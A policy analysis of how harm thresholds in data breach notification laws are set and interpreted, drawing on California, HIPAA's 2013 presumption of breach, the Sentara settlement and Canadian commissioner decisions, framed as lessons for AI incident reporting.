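# How harm thresholds in breach notification laws are interpreted, and what AI incident reporting can learn from them

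## What is a harm threshold, and why do disclosure laws have one?

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell a regulator, the people affected, or both, when it loses control of personal data. California passed the first American one in 2002, and all fifty states now have their own, as do the European Union, Canada and Australia. US securities law also requires listed companies to tell investors about incidents that matter to the business, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place a comparable duty on the companies that train the most capable AI models.

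Hardly any of these laws require organisations to report every incident. Each law has a trigger, the event or finding that starts the duty to report. In many of them, the trigger is a harm threshold, which means it depends on how much harm has happened or is likely. The organisation that suffered or caused the incident usually decides whether the incident reaches the threshold, which is called self-assessment.

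### Who receives a report

People whose data has leaked need to be told quickly and plainly what they can do about it. Verstraete and Zarsky (2021), in *Optimizing Breach Notification*, list the usual remedies: cancel the card, freeze the credit file, change a password used on several sites. A notice could serve that purpose without naming the firm. A regulator has more use for the scale of the incident and the categories of data involved, because it has to decide whether to investigate and find out whether the same weakness is appearing elsewhere.

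Investors want to know how an incident affects a company's finances. A ransomware attack that stops a factory for a week may matter a great deal to them even if it involves no personal data. A leak that seriously harms a few patients may not affect the share price.

### Four triggers and one spreadsheet

Suppose a clinic employee attaches the wrong file to an email and sends a spreadsheet of 600 patients' names and appointment dates to a company that shouldn't have it. The file contains no diagnoses or card numbers. Whether the clinic must report the breach depends on which of four kinds of trigger applies.

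The simplest trigger is unauthorised acquisition, meaning that someone who should not have the data has obtained it. California uses this trigger. In a minority of states, including Florida and New Jersey, unauthorised access is enough, according to The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Proposed Model Data Breach Notification Law* (2024), written by a group of American privacy lawyers, technologists and regulators. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), the clinic would not have had to disclose the breach, because the bill covered only names combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or the details needed to get into a financial account.

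The list of data types has since grown. The current text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), includes medical information, which covers anything about a person's medical history, condition, treatment or diagnosis. An appointment date arguably qualifies. If it does, the clinic has 30 days from discovering the breach to write to every Californian on the spreadsheet, and if there are more than 500 of them, it must also send a sample letter to the state's Attorney General. The text makes no exception for cases where harm is unlikely. The list still acts partly as a threshold, because legislators decided in advance which data is dangerous to lose.

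Under the second kind of trigger, likely harm, the clinic has to consider the consequences of the breach. *Risk of Harm Standards in Breach Notification* (Burg, 2021) quotes Ohio's wording, which is a "material risk of identity theft or other fraud". A caller who knows the date of someone's appointment could be a convincing impostor, but one misdirected email probably doesn't create a material risk of fraud. Singapore's guidance, by contrast, counts psychological, emotional and reputational harm, so the answer depends on the type of clinic. A dentist could probably stay silent, but an addiction clinic could be less sure, because a name alone would reveal that the person was a patient there.

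A presumption of reportability turns the question round: the firm must report unless it can show that the incident falls below the threshold. The American health privacy rules, made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), work like this. The clinic starts from the assumption that it must notify, and escapes only by demonstrating a "low probability" that the information has been compromised. The Sedona Conference sets out the four factors it would have to weigh:

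- how sensitive the data is;
- who received it, and whether that recipient has a duty of confidentiality;
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the clinic has since reduced the risk, for instance by getting the file destroyed.

The clinic has a decent case for not notifying patients if the recipient is one of its own contractors and confirms in writing that it deleted the file without opening it. That case would be hard to make if the recipient is a stranger who never answers, and the clinic should then send a letter to all 600 patients.

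The last kind of trigger is importance to investors. Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For a listed hospital group with hundreds of sites, a breach involving 600 appointment dates would almost certainly not be material, so the group could write to every affected patient without telling the market. The answer might be less clear for a small listed company whose whole business depends on confidentiality.

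### How bad, how likely, and who must prove it

Words like "significant" and "likely" combine decisions that a legislator can make separately. One is how bad the harm must be. Indiana's law covers identity deception, identity theft and fraud. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers discrimination and damage to reputation. Some American statutes leave harm undefined, and The Sedona Conference expects firms that must interpret the word themselves to conclude that there was no harm.

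A threshold also sets how likely the harm must be. In Indiana it is enough that the breach "could result in" one of the listed harms, while one of the grounds for notice in Massachusetts is a "substantial risk" of identity theft or fraud. In 2008 the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) recommended notice where an acquisition "may give rise to a real risk of serious harm". The ALRC's *Submissions and consultations* records that some of those consulted thought this was too low and wanted notice only where such a risk was "likely" to result. These differences in wording can decide whether notice is required. Suppose there is a one-in-fifty chance that a violent former partner learns from the spreadsheet where one of the patients will be next Tuesday. That patient would be covered by a "could" test but not by a "likely" one, even though the harm is extremely serious.

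Harm thresholds can also differ in where they place the burden of proof. The model law that The Sedona Conference proposes uses two rules. For the most sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers, login details and sensitive health information, a firm must notify unless it determines that harm is unlikely. For less sensitive data, such as a date of birth, it must notify only if it determines that harm is likely. The two rules will mostly give the same result when the facts are clear. When the firm does not know what happened, it must notify under the first rule but not under the second.

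### How California began without a harm test

This kind of doubt led to the California law. In early April 2002 an intruder got into the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, which held names, Social Security numbers and payroll details for all 265,000 state employees. *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner, 2003) reports that the server was outside the centre's firewall and that the breach was discovered on 7 May, during routine maintenance. Employees heard about it on 21 May, after a crime task force had told the centre to keep quiet during the investigation.

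The centre's director reportedly said there was no evidence that the intruder had accessed the workers' personal information, but also told a state senate subcommittee, "I don't think we will ever be one-hundred percent sure". Skinner thinks it more likely that the centre had no information either way. Under a test of likely harm, its managers could have cited the lack of evidence as a reason not to notify anyone.

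State Senator Steve Peace reworked a pending bill in response. According to comments from a committee hearing that June, events of this sort often "go completely unreported", out of embarrassment or fear of losing business. Many businesses lobbied to require notice only when there was proof that the intruder had taken the data. Legislators refused, and required notice when an unauthorised person has acquired the data or "is reasonably believed" to have acquired it. Skinner's explanation is that the only real proof would often be a case of identity theft, and by then a warning would be too late to prevent it. The law took effect on 1 July 2003 with no harm test, and the legislature did not add one when it amended the law in 2025.

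Skinner and the Sedona Conference disagree about whether poor monitoring leads firms to send more notices or fewer. Skinner expected more, since these firms could not rule anything out. The Sedona Conference worries that a firm will keep fewer logs so that it can claim it cannot establish that data was acquired. Either can be right, depending on whether a regulator or court holds the missing logs against the firm.

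### When the clock starts

The effect of a deadline depends on what starts it. A 30-day limit that ran from the intrusion in the Teale breach would have expired before anyone at the centre knew that something was wrong. If the limit ran from discovery, it would have ended on 6 June, and the centre would have met it with two weeks to spare. If it ran from the centre's own finding that the breach was reportable, it would have had no fixed end, because the managers would have controlled when they reached that finding.

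Existing laws mostly avoid the first of these starting points and use one of the other two. California's 30-day deadline runs from discovery or notification of the breach, with an allowance for working out its scope. The GDPR gives a firm 72 hours from learning of a breach to tell the regulator. Canada requires an organisation to notify as soon as feasible after it determines that a breach has occurred, and a US listed company has four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material. If the deadline runs from discovery, firms have some reason not to look for breaches, which Skinner calls a company "keeping itself in the dark". They have a reason to deliberate slowly if it runs from their own finding.

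California's experience suggests that vague deadlines do damage, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Until 2026, the state required notification "without unreasonable delay" but set no fixed number of days. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that introduced a 30-day deadline, reports that the Attorney General was notified of over 240 large breaches in roughly the first half of 2025. Many of those notices came more than a year after the data was first accessed. But that interval includes the time taken to detect the breach as well as the time taken to give notice, and a deadline that starts at discovery can only shorten the latter.

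### Why later laws added a threshold

The main objection to California's approach, that it leads to unnecessary notices, is as old as the law. In 2002 the Investment Company Institute, which represents the mutual fund industry, argued that notices sent on mere suspicion would alarm people needlessly. Other critics thought people who received too many notices would start ignoring the ones that mattered. Most other state legislatures came to agree. By 2019 more than 40 state laws had a harm threshold, according to *Seeking Solutions* (2019), a report by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Hunton Andrews Kurth that itself argues for one.

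Australia also chose a harm threshold when it made notification compulsory in 2018, even though one reason for compulsion was that firms fearing for their reputation might "undersupply notification" if left alone, according to the law firm Holding Redlich (2021). The government's consultation paper had defended a "relatively higher notification threshold" as a way to prevent "notification fatigue" and needless administrative cost, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Mandatory data breach notification scheme Australia* (2016) reports.

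The fatigue argument is plausible, since someone who has already frozen their credit file gains little from a fifth letter telling them to do it again. Direct evidence for it is limited. *Survey finds Australians suffering cyber breach fatigue* (Williams, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 people, commissioned by a law firm, in which 22% said they would do nothing after a breach notice and 52% said they had taken, or would take, every recommended step. The poll does not show that the number of letters caused the inaction. The content of the letters may also contribute. The Sedona Conference describes the typical letter as vague, standard text that tells people not to panic and says little about how to protect themselves.

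Too many trivial reports also take up regulators' staff time that serious incidents need, and European authorities have complained of over-notification. But regulators can sort the reports they receive in a way that individuals who get many breach letters cannot, so the two groups need not share a threshold. Federal guidance issued in 2005 already sets separate thresholds for American banks. A bank must tell its regulator about any unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, but must tell its customers only if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible.

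A threshold also saves firms the cost of sending some letters, but part of that saving goes to the inquiry that justifies not sending them, which sometimes requires forensic investigators and staff to read through files by hand. During the inquiry, the people whose data was exposed don't know about the breach.

The more serious problem is that the organization responsible for the breach judges whether it was harmful. If the clinic decides that its email was harmless, it avoids sending the letters, facing angry patients and perhaps an investigation, while the 600 people who would bear the consequences of a mistake have no say. A harm threshold also gives firms a respectable argument that the law does not require disclosure. Verstraete and Zarsky point out that the threat of bad publicity, which is supposed to make firms careful with data, also makes them underreport, especially when they have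 such an argument.

Several proposals and statutes accept the threshold but try to involve an outside party in the firm's decision. *Notification of Data Security Breaches* (Schwartz and Janger, 2007) proposes that an outside body scrutinise each firm's decision about whether to tell the people affected. In Vermont, a firm that relies on the harm exemption must inform the Attorney General, and Alaska has a similar rule. Florida requires the firm to consult law enforcement agencies.

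The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Hunton Andrews Kurth say that a company facing many different laws after one breach typically follows a higher standard than it needs to and notifies everyone. That may well be true of breaches that a firm must report somewhere. But if the firm has judged an incident harmless everywhere, people outside it may never learn that it made a judgment they could check, unless a rule like Vermont's applies.

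## What happened when US health privacy law reversed the burden of proof?

American health privacy law had an ordinary harm threshold from 2009 until 2013, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced it with a presumption that incidents must be reported. HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the HIPAA rules against hospitals, doctors, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. On paper, organisations had carried the burden of proof from the start, so the change was not strictly a reversal. HHS changed the question they had to answer and made explicit that they must notify if they can't answer it.

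### The 2009 test

Congress created the duty to report health breaches in 2009. It defined a breach as improper access, use or disclosure that "compromises the security or privacy" of health information, but did not define "compromises". In an interim rule that August, HHS interpreted the word to mean posing "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm to the individual" (Federal Register, 2009). This aligned the rule with many state laws and with the guidance that federal agencies already followed. HHS also wanted to spare patients frequent letters about trivial incidents.

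HHS gave the example of a hospital that wrongly disclosed a patient's name and the fact that the patient had received services there. This would break the privacy rules, but HHS thought it might not pose a significant risk of harm, in which case it would not be a reportable breach. The risk was higher if the disclosure revealed the type of service, such as oncology, or included a Social Security or account number. The clinic that emailed out 600 names and appointment dates would therefore have had a good argument for not notifying anyone, unless it specialised in something like cancer or addiction.

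The interim rule already required organisations to document their risk assessments and to show, if necessary, that no breach had occurred. But some readers of the rule asked HHS whether organisations had to notify unless they had ruled out a significant risk, or only if they had found one. The two readings lead to opposite results when the facts are unclear, for instance when a letter goes to the wrong address and nobody knows whether the person living there opened it.

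### Why HHS dropped the harm test

HHS (2013) counted about 60 comments in favour of keeping the harm test, from health providers, insurers, professional associations and some members of Congress, and about 10 against, mainly from other members of Congress and consumer groups. Supporters argued that the organisation knows most about the incident and so can best judge its likely effects. Opponents wanted notice of every improper disclosure, so that patients could assess the risk themselves.

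A few opponents agreed that some incidents were too minor to report, but wanted organisations to assess the risk to the information instead of the risk of harm to the person. HHS largely adopted this idea in its final rule of January 2013. Any improper use or disclosure now counts as a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a "low probability" that the information was compromised. Organisations had until 23 September 2013 to comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *HIPAA Omnibus Rule Reshapes Landscape for Health Care Privacy, Security Compliance*.

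HHS thought some organisations had read "significant risk" as a much higher threshold than it intended. It also accepted that "harm to an individual" was too subjective and would lead different organisations to different results. HHS presented the presumption as a clarification of what it had always meant. If it was, the new rule should have changed the behaviour only of organisations that had misread the old one, but HHS did not estimate how many had.

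HHS rejected the simpler alternative of requiring notice after every incident. It thought some incidents were too minor to warrant a letter to the patient, such as when a hospital faxes a record to the wrong doctor's practice and the doctor calls to say that the fax arrived in error and has been destroyed. Encrypted data also stayed outside the reporting duty. But HHS removed an exemption for data stripped of names, other direct identifiers, birth dates and zip codes. An organisation that loses such data must now assess the incident, although HHS expected most of these assessments to conclude that no notice was needed, as before.

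### How an organisation shows a low probability

An organisation has to weigh all four factors together (the data, the recipient, any viewing and any mitigation), and HHS gives examples for each.

A list of names, addresses and hospital identification numbers is "obviously identifiable", and HHS expects that it will usually fail the test, even without diagnoses. A list of discharge dates and diagnoses without names is harder to judge, because someone in a small community might still recognise a patient. The risk of identification also depends on who receives the data. An employer who receives treatment dates and diagnoses could match them to days when particular employees were absent.

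HHS gives two examples of how to judge whether anyone acquired or viewed the data. If an organisation recovers a stolen laptop and a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files, the organisation can conclude that nobody acquired them. If a stranger opens a misaddressed letter and phones to report the mistake, she has still acquired and viewed the information. A promise to destroy the data reduces the risk, but HHS gives more weight to a promise from another hospital, which is also bound by the privacy rules, than to one from some other third parties.

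These examples are more concrete than anything in the usual state harm test, but HHS did not define "compromised". Organisations also still consider harm under the first factor, which includes whether a recipient could use the data "in a manner adverse to the individual", and two hospitals could disagree about that. The clearer improvement is that notification is the default. A hospital that cannot find out whether anyone opened a file cannot show a low probability of compromise, so it must notify. It can also notify without an assessment, so only organisations that want to avoid notifying have to do one. AI incident laws could borrow this default more easily than the rule's other features.

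The organisation must keep enough documentation to prove its case. One commenter wanted HHS to make organisations hire an independent assessor, but HHS declined, saying the burden of proof already gave organisations "adequate incentive" to be diligent. Organisations do not have to send HHS their findings that an incident was not a breach. So if a hospital wrongly decides against reporting, HHS will normally learn of it only if a patient or employee complains, or if HHS investigates the hospital for another reason.

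Taking longer to decide whether an incident is reportable does not extend the notification deadline. Under the interim rule, a breach counted as discovered when the organisation learned of the incident.

### Above and below 500 people

An organisation must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, however many people it affects. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the organisation must notify HHS at the same time as the patients, and HHS publishes the breach on its website. If more than 500 of those affected live in one state, the organisation must also inform prominent local media. Organisations can report breaches affecting fewer than 500 people to HHS once a year, within 60 days of the end of the calendar year.

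HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024 covers 74,299 small breaches and 663 large ones. The small breaches accounted for 99% of the reports but well under 1% of the people affected, with an average of between four and five people each. The large breaches affected about 243 million people, 192 million of them in a single hacking incident. HHS opened investigations into every large breach and two of the small ones.

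This seems a sensible way to divide limited staff time, and it partly answers the complaint that a low threshold overwhelms the regulator. HHS can accept tens of thousands of minor reports a year because it investigates hardly any of them. But it also gives an organisation a strong reason to keep its count of affected patients below 500, a count that depends on the organisation's own assessment.

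### Sentara counted 8 patients out of 577

The best-known failure of such an assessment involved Sentara Hospitals, a group in Virginia and North Carolina. In April 2017 someone complained to HHS that Sentara had sent them a bill with another patient's information enclosed. According to HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with the group, signed in November 2019, Sentara had merged the billing statements of 577 patients with mailing labels for 16,342 other people. Sentara did a risk assessment and then reported a breach affecting eight patients.

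The letters contained names, account numbers and dates of service. Rivkin Radler's *Sentara in $2.175 Million Settlement for Improper HIPAA Breach Reporting* explains that Sentara reported only eight of the 577 patients because the others' letters included no diagnosis or other medical information. HHS told Sentara that all 577 counted, but Sentara "persisted in its refusal" to report the rest. This account of Sentara's reasoning comes from HHS's press release. JD Supra notes that the settlement itself does not explain the figure of eight.

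Under the 2013 rule, Sentara should have asked whether it had improperly disclosed protected health information. It had disclosed such information improperly for all 577 patients, because a name with a hospital account number and a date of service identifies a patient and shows that the person received care. The presumption of breach therefore covered all 577. Sentara could then have used the four factors to try to show a low probability of compromise for some of them.

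Sentara wrongly treated the absence of a diagnosis as taking 569 patients outside the presumption of a breach. The type of data is only one of the factors to weigh in rebutting that presumption, and the others would not have helped Sentara much. The letters had gone to strangers, and at least one of them had opened the envelope and read enough to complain. Four years earlier, HHS had published an example involving names, addresses and hospital identification numbers, which was very close to what Sentara had sent.

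Sentara's position would have been easier to defend under the 2009 test. The test's example of a name and the bare fact of hospital treatment would have helped Sentara, although the account numbers would have counted against it. HHS would have had to argue about whether strangers who knew these details posed a significant risk to the patients. Under the presumption, HHS could simply say that Sentara had not made its case.

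The lower count also moved the incident from the large category to the small one. HHS puts a breach affecting 577 people on its public list and, under its current practice, automatically investigates it, while a breach affecting eight goes into the annual batch. Nothing in the settlement suggests that Sentara reported the lower count for this reason.

Sentara paid $2.175 million without admitting liability. The payment also covered a separate allegation that Sentara had let its parent company handle patient data without the required contract, so the amount doesn't show what failing to report costs on its own.

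### Did organisations report more after 2013?

Breach reports have risen a great deal since the change. The earlier figures below are HHS counts that two law firms summarised. Bricker's *Federal Government Report on Data Breaches in Health Care* gives the figures for large breaches, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New HIPAA Reports to Congress Shed Light on OCR Enforcement* (2014) gives those for small ones. The 2024 figures come from HHS's report to Congress.

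| Year | Breaches affecting 500 or more people | Smaller breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 236 | 25,705 |
| 2012 | 222 | 21,194 |
| 2024 | 663 | 74,299 |

Between 2012 and 2024, the number of large breaches roughly tripled and the number of small ones grew about three and a half times. The presumption probably did not cause the rise in large breaches. Hacking accounted for 81% of them in 2024, and a hospital that lost half a million records in a ransomware attack would probably have had to report it under the old test too.

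Small breaches are more likely to reflect the change in the rule, because they include the misdirected letters and faxes for which the two tests can give different results. Hacking does not obviously explain their growth, since the most common type in 2024 was unauthorised access or disclosure, and the data was most often on paper. The increase is therefore consistent with the presumption having had an effect, but also with better detection, more staff training and growth in the number of organisations that the rules cover, all of which could matter over twelve years. The count of small breaches fell by 18% between 2011 and 2012 without any change in the rule, so even a jump in 2014 would have been hard to interpret.

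To test the presumption properly, researchers would need to know what share of the incidents they assessed organisations decided not to report, before and after the change. If the presumption works, that share should have fallen. HHS doesn't have these figures because organisations keep their findings in their own files.

### What a written finding changes in state law

Outside California and the few other states without a harm test, small differences in wording decide what happens when a firm doesn't know how risky a breach was. Ohio makes the risk of fraud part of the definition of a breach, so a firm that has found no such risk can say that there was no breach. In New Mexico, a firm is exempt from notifying only if it determines "after an appropriate investigation" that there is no significant risk of identity theft or fraud, according to Burg's quotation of the law. In New Jersey, a firm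 must establish that misuse is not reasonably possible, according to The Sedona Conference. A firm that never investigates would struggle to rely on the New Mexico or New Jersey exemption, so both work much like the HIPAA presumption, though few people describe them that way.

Some laws also impose duties on organisations that decide not to notify. Burg advises firms to check whether they can make the finding on their own, whether they must put it in writing, and how long they must keep the record. HIPAA requires organisations to keep an internal record. Alaska, Vermont and Florida go further by involving outside officials.

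A written finding is useful even if the firm only keeps it on file. It records the firm's reasons before anyone knows whether the breach led to fraud, so the firm cannot easily invent better ones later. Investigators can also compare findings across incidents. Burg warns that notifying people after some misdirected letters but not after others with the same data can be a red flag to regulators, and written findings make that pattern much easier to see. If the law requires a record and the firm has none, a regulator can prove a violation without arguing about harm.

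But a stored finding is useful only once someone asks to see it. For two years under the settlement, each time Sentara concluded that an incident was not a breach, it had to send HHS a full description and a copy of any risk assessment within 15 days. If HHS disagreed, Sentara had to revise the assessment and notify the patients.

The Sedona Conference is critical of rules of this kind, which it calls "run it by the regulator" provisions, and sees them as evidence that the underlying harm tests are too vague. The tests probably are too vague, but that is a weak argument against the rules, since the HIPAA test is more specific than most and Sentara still misapplied it. Staff time is a more practical problem. A regulator that investigated two small breaches out of 74,299 would not read every hospital's findings of no breach, but it could read a sample.

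## How have Canada and Australia read "significant harm" and "serious harm"?

Canada and Australia both use the kind of harm threshold that American health privacy law dropped in 2013. A Canadian organisation must report a breach that creates a "real risk of significant harm", while an Australian one must report a breach that is "likely to result in serious harm". In Canada, privacy commissioners have done most of the interpreting, in well over a thousand decisions about particular breaches. Australian courts had barely considered their country's threshold until October 2025, when the Federal Court penalised a pathology company, in part because it had investigated a breach poorly before deciding not to report it.

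### The Canadian test

Under section 10.1 of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), usually called PIPEDA, an organisation must report a breach to the federal Privacy Commissioner and notify the people affected if the facts make it reasonable to think that the breach creates a real risk of significant harm to anyone. A firm's sincere belief that nobody will be harmed is therefore no defence if the belief is unreasonable.

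Significant harm includes:

- physical injury and humiliation;
- harm to someone's reputation or relationships;
- losing a job, or missing out on business or professional openings;
- identity theft, financial loss and a worse credit record;
- lost or damaged property.

The Act's list of significant harms is open-ended and much broader than the fraud and identity theft that many American states cover. Banks (2024) points out in *What Is the Threshold for Reporting and Individual Notification?* that a firm probably can't argue that a particular humiliation or financial loss was too small to count, because the Act names both as significant harms.

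To decide whether the risk is real, an organisation must consider how sensitive the information is and how likely it is that someone has misused it or will. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *2019 Breach record inspections* illustrates sensitivity by comparing two misdirected mailing lists, one from a tennis club and one from an HIV clinic. Both might contain only names and addresses, but the clinic's list would reveal much more about the people on it.

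PIPEDA also requires organisations to record every breach, including those they decide not to report. They must keep each record for 24 months and give it to the commissioner on request. These duties began in November 2018. According to the Times Colonist, firms reported 680 breaches in the following year, six times as many as the year before.

### How Alberta reads "real risk"

Alberta has its own privacy law for private organisations, with a nearly identical threshold, and has required breach reports since May 2010. An organisation reports to the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner, who can then order it to notify the people affected. The commissioner therefore decides whether people must be notified, but the organisation still decides whether to report the breach in the first place. Failing to report is an offence, with a fine of up to C$100,000 for an organisation.

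Alberta OIPC's *Guidance for Notifying the Commissioner about a Privacy Breach under PIPA* (2024) interprets "significant" harm as harm that is important, meaningful and has non-trivial consequences. Embarrassment and hurt can qualify. A "real risk" must be more than "mere speculation or conjecture", and the harm must result from the breach. An organisation must also explain its reasoning, and the OIPC does not accept a bare rating of "low", "medium" or "high" as an assessment.

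For fourteen years, Alberta's OIPC published every decision in which it required an organisation to notify people of a breach. It stopped doing so as a general practice in April 2024, after covering more than 1,450 breaches, according to its *PIPA Privacy Breach Process* (2024). Firms can still consult the old decisions, but new precedents are now added only when the commissioner chooses to publish them.

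Alberta OIPC's *PIPA Breach Report 2022* (2022) analyses 1,953 decisions on breaches reported up to March 2021. The commissioner found a real risk of significant harm in 68% of them and no such risk in 22%, and had no jurisdiction over the rest. The findings differed greatly depending on the cause of the breach.

| Cause of breach | Decisions | Real risk found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and other deception | 178 | 160 | 90% |
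| Hacked or infected systems | 594 | 500 | 84% |
| Theft of devices or papers | 259 | 204 | 79% |
| Failure to secure data | 200 | 132 | 66% |
| Misdirected messages | 481 | 197 | 41% |

Malicious intent is nearly enough by itself to meet the threshold. Accidents are more likely to fall below it, especially if the unintended recipient reported the mistake, is someone the organisation trusts, or confirms having destroyed the data. The commissioner also counts it against an organisation if it exposed data and cannot tell whether anyone looked at it. That gives Alberta firms a reason to keep logs, whereas The Sedona Conference feared that American harm tests would discourage firms from keeping them.

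The share of decisions finding a real risk rose from 40% in the first year to 80% in the last. Alberta OIPC thinks organisations got better at judging the threshold, so minor breaches made up a smaller share of their reports. Part of the rise came from a change in the types of breaches reported, as hacked or infected systems went from 8% of decisions in the first year to 43% in the last. But the share finding a real risk also rose among misdirected messages, from 28% in the first three years to 53% in the last three. Organisations may have learned not to report the harmless ones, or the commissioner may have become stricter. The figures don't show how much each explanation contributed, or how many serious breaches organisations mistakenly left unreported.

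Many organisations notify people without waiting for an order. In every year from 2012 onwards, at least 80% of those that reported to the commissioner had already notified people. Data Protection Report (2022) adds that organisations had done so even in 52% of the cases where the commissioner found no real risk. Caution therefore seems common, at least among organisations that report.

### One chance in a million

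The best-known Alberta decision concerns a 2011 breach at Epsilon, a marketing company that held the email addresses of Best Buy's customers. Frank Work, then the commissioner, had no evidence that anyone had suffered harm. He expected criminals to send customers convincing emails that appeared to come from Best Buy, and thought a few people would open an infected attachment or give away more information. Criminals had succeeded with this method before, so in his view the risk was not speculative.

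Work then added that even if each customer had only a one in a million chance of being misled, at least two people in Canada would be affected. That implies a breach of at least two million addresses. Banks, who quotes this argument, calls it an odd way to decide whether harm is speculative.

The argument is a better reason to notify a regulator than to notify the people affected. A regulator has good reason to care that a breach will probably hurt someone, even if nobody can tell whom. But Alberta's commissioner can order notice only to individuals "to whom there is a real risk", and under Work's hypothetical figure each customer's risk was tiny. His first argument, that this kind of fraud was common and often worked, is a stronger basis for the decision.

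A later case concerned Uber, from which two hackers took data about riders and drivers in 2016 and demanded a ransom. Uber paid, and the hackers assured it that they had destroyed the data. The company notified drivers, whose licence details were in the data, but not riders. IT World Canada reports that Uber sent Alberta's commissioner a copy of the notice it had given to the Dutch regulator in November 2017, but maintained that the riders faced no real risk of significant harm.

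The commissioner disagreed and in February 2018 ordered Uber to notify riders. The stolen data included names, mobile numbers, email addresses and scrambled passwords, according to Aird & Berlis' *Phishing Risk Deemed Sufficient in Alberta*. Uber had only the hackers' assurance that the data was gone. Uber replied that it had seen no evidence of fraud or misuse and planned to ask a court to review the ruling, Global News reported.

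Three years later, in *Setoguchi v. Uber* (2021), an Alberta court refused to infer harm from the same breach. People affected by it had sought permission to bring a class action, and the judge found no evidence that any of them had suffered actual harm or loss. Banks takes this as a sign that commissioners would need some evidence of harm if a firm challenged them in court. That may be right, since the judge referred to PIPEDA's definition of significant harm. But a breach can create a real risk of harm that never occurs. Compensation depends on what people have lost, usually assessed years after the event, whereas a reporting threshold depends on what might happen to them, assessed while a warning could still help.

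Alberta has applied its test to very small breaches too. In 2018 a student on placement at YWCA Calgary, a charity, forwarded an email to a client instead of a colleague with the same name. The email contained one person's name, email address and possible times for an intake appointment. Carters' *Alberta Privacy Commissioner Finds Real Risk of Significant Harm from Accidental Email* (2019) reports that the commissioner still found a real risk of significant harm and required the charity to notify that person. On that approach, the clinic that emailed 600 names and appointment dates to the wrong company would probably have to notify the people affected if it were in Alberta, unless it could show that the recipient had deleted the file.

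The federal commissioner has sometimes been more lenient. Dentons describes an alarm company that set up its customer accounts wrongly, so that about 20 customers could see the details of 3,340 others, including addresses, the locations of door sensors and whether an emergency contact had a key to the house. These details would be useful to a burglar, yet the commissioner found no real risk of significant harm in a report released in June 2024, according to *Alarm company mishandled breach complaints, but no 'real risk of significant harm'* (Coutu, 2024). The commissioner may have decided that the low probability of misuse outweighed the sensitivity of the data, since the mistake was accidental and only a small group of customers had access.

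### MGM did not start its Canadian assessment

The federal commissioner was much less forgiving of MGM Resorts, an American hotel and casino company (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Investigation into MGM breach highlights how to assess risk*, 2022). In July 2019 a hacker copied a database of MGM guests and offered it for sale online. MGM bought a copy from the hacker, who agreed to take down the offer. By early August the company could identify specific information in the records, and in September it began notifying guests and regulators in the United States.

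MGM told nobody in Canada at first. The commissioner learned of the breach from news reports in February 2020, when the data was on sale again, and contacted the company. MGM analysed the Canadian records only after that contact, and found 1,934,090 Canadians in the data, including 5,635 whose passport, health card or other government number had leaked. It reported the breach on 3 June 2020, almost eleven months after discovering it.

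MGM argued that the Canadians faced no real risk because the data was disorganised, possibly out of date and mostly not sensitive, and an outsider would find it extremely hard to use. The commissioner's technical staff tested how hard it was to use on a sample, and sorted the data into usable form without much time or effort. MGM also said it knew of no harm to any guest. The commissioner answered that someone could have misused the data without MGM noticing, or could still do so.

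MGM was wrong about the risk, but the commissioner put more weight on its failure to assess it. The report accepts that investigating a breach can take weeks or months, but faults MGM because it "did not even start" assessing the risk to Canadians until the commissioner called. MGM agreed to change its procedures by the end of June 2022, and the commissioner imposed no fine.

### What firms wrote in their own records

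The MGM breach became public because journalists wrote about it. In 2019, the commissioner inspected 237 breach records at seven telecommunications companies to see how firms judge breaches that never reach the news.

In 40% of the records, the commissioner could not find enough information to understand how the company had assessed the risk. Some companies had withheld all or part of a record because they said it contained confidential legal advice, while other records contained little or no explanation. One company recorded that an employee had let an unauthorised person into a customer's account and that this created no real risk, but did not explain why. It later explained that the employee had noticed the mistake at once and that the customer had identified the person as a relative who could be given access.

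About 20% of the records described unreported breaches that the company perhaps should have reported. This figure combines cases in which the commissioner disagreed with the company and cases in which the record lacked enough detail to judge, so it doesn't measure how often companies were wrong. It also comes from seven large firms in one industry. Even so, it is rare evidence about decisions that regulators normally don't see, and HHS has no comparable figure for American hospitals.

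Of the records that did explain the assessment, only 32% considered both parts of the test, the sensitivity of the data and the probability of misuse, while 55% considered probability alone. A company that considers only probability will tend to dismiss a misdirected email from an HIV clinic as easily as one from a tennis club.

The commissioner also noticed that few of the records involved loss (1%), theft (4%) or employee snooping (3%). Among breaches that firms of all kinds had reported, 11% involved loss, 8% theft and 7% employee misuse, which includes snooping. The two sets of breaches aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that some incidents never reached the privacy team. If front-line staff don't recognise a breach or pass it on, no one assesses it against the harm threshold.

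Five of the seven companies used a risk checklist. The commissioner recommended open-ended questions over tick-boxes, because similar breaches can carry different risks for different people. In March 2025 the commissioner's office launched an online assessment tool, meant to turn the office's guidance into a structured method, according to Blaney McMurtry's *New Tool Introduced by the OPC Helps Organizations Assess Real Risk* (2025). McCarthy Tétrault likens it to a choose-your-own-adventure story. A shared tool should make firms' assessments more consistent and remind them to consider both factors. It presumably can't correct wrong facts that a firm enters, and the firm still decides what to do with the result.

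### Australia's two duties

The Australian scheme distinguishes between suspecting a serious breach and having grounds to believe one has occurred. Halley (2025) explains in *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* that organisations must report an "eligible data breach", which is unauthorised access to or disclosure of personal information that a reasonable person would conclude is likely to result in serious harm to any of the people concerned. Lost information also counts if unauthorised access is likely and would probably lead to such harm.

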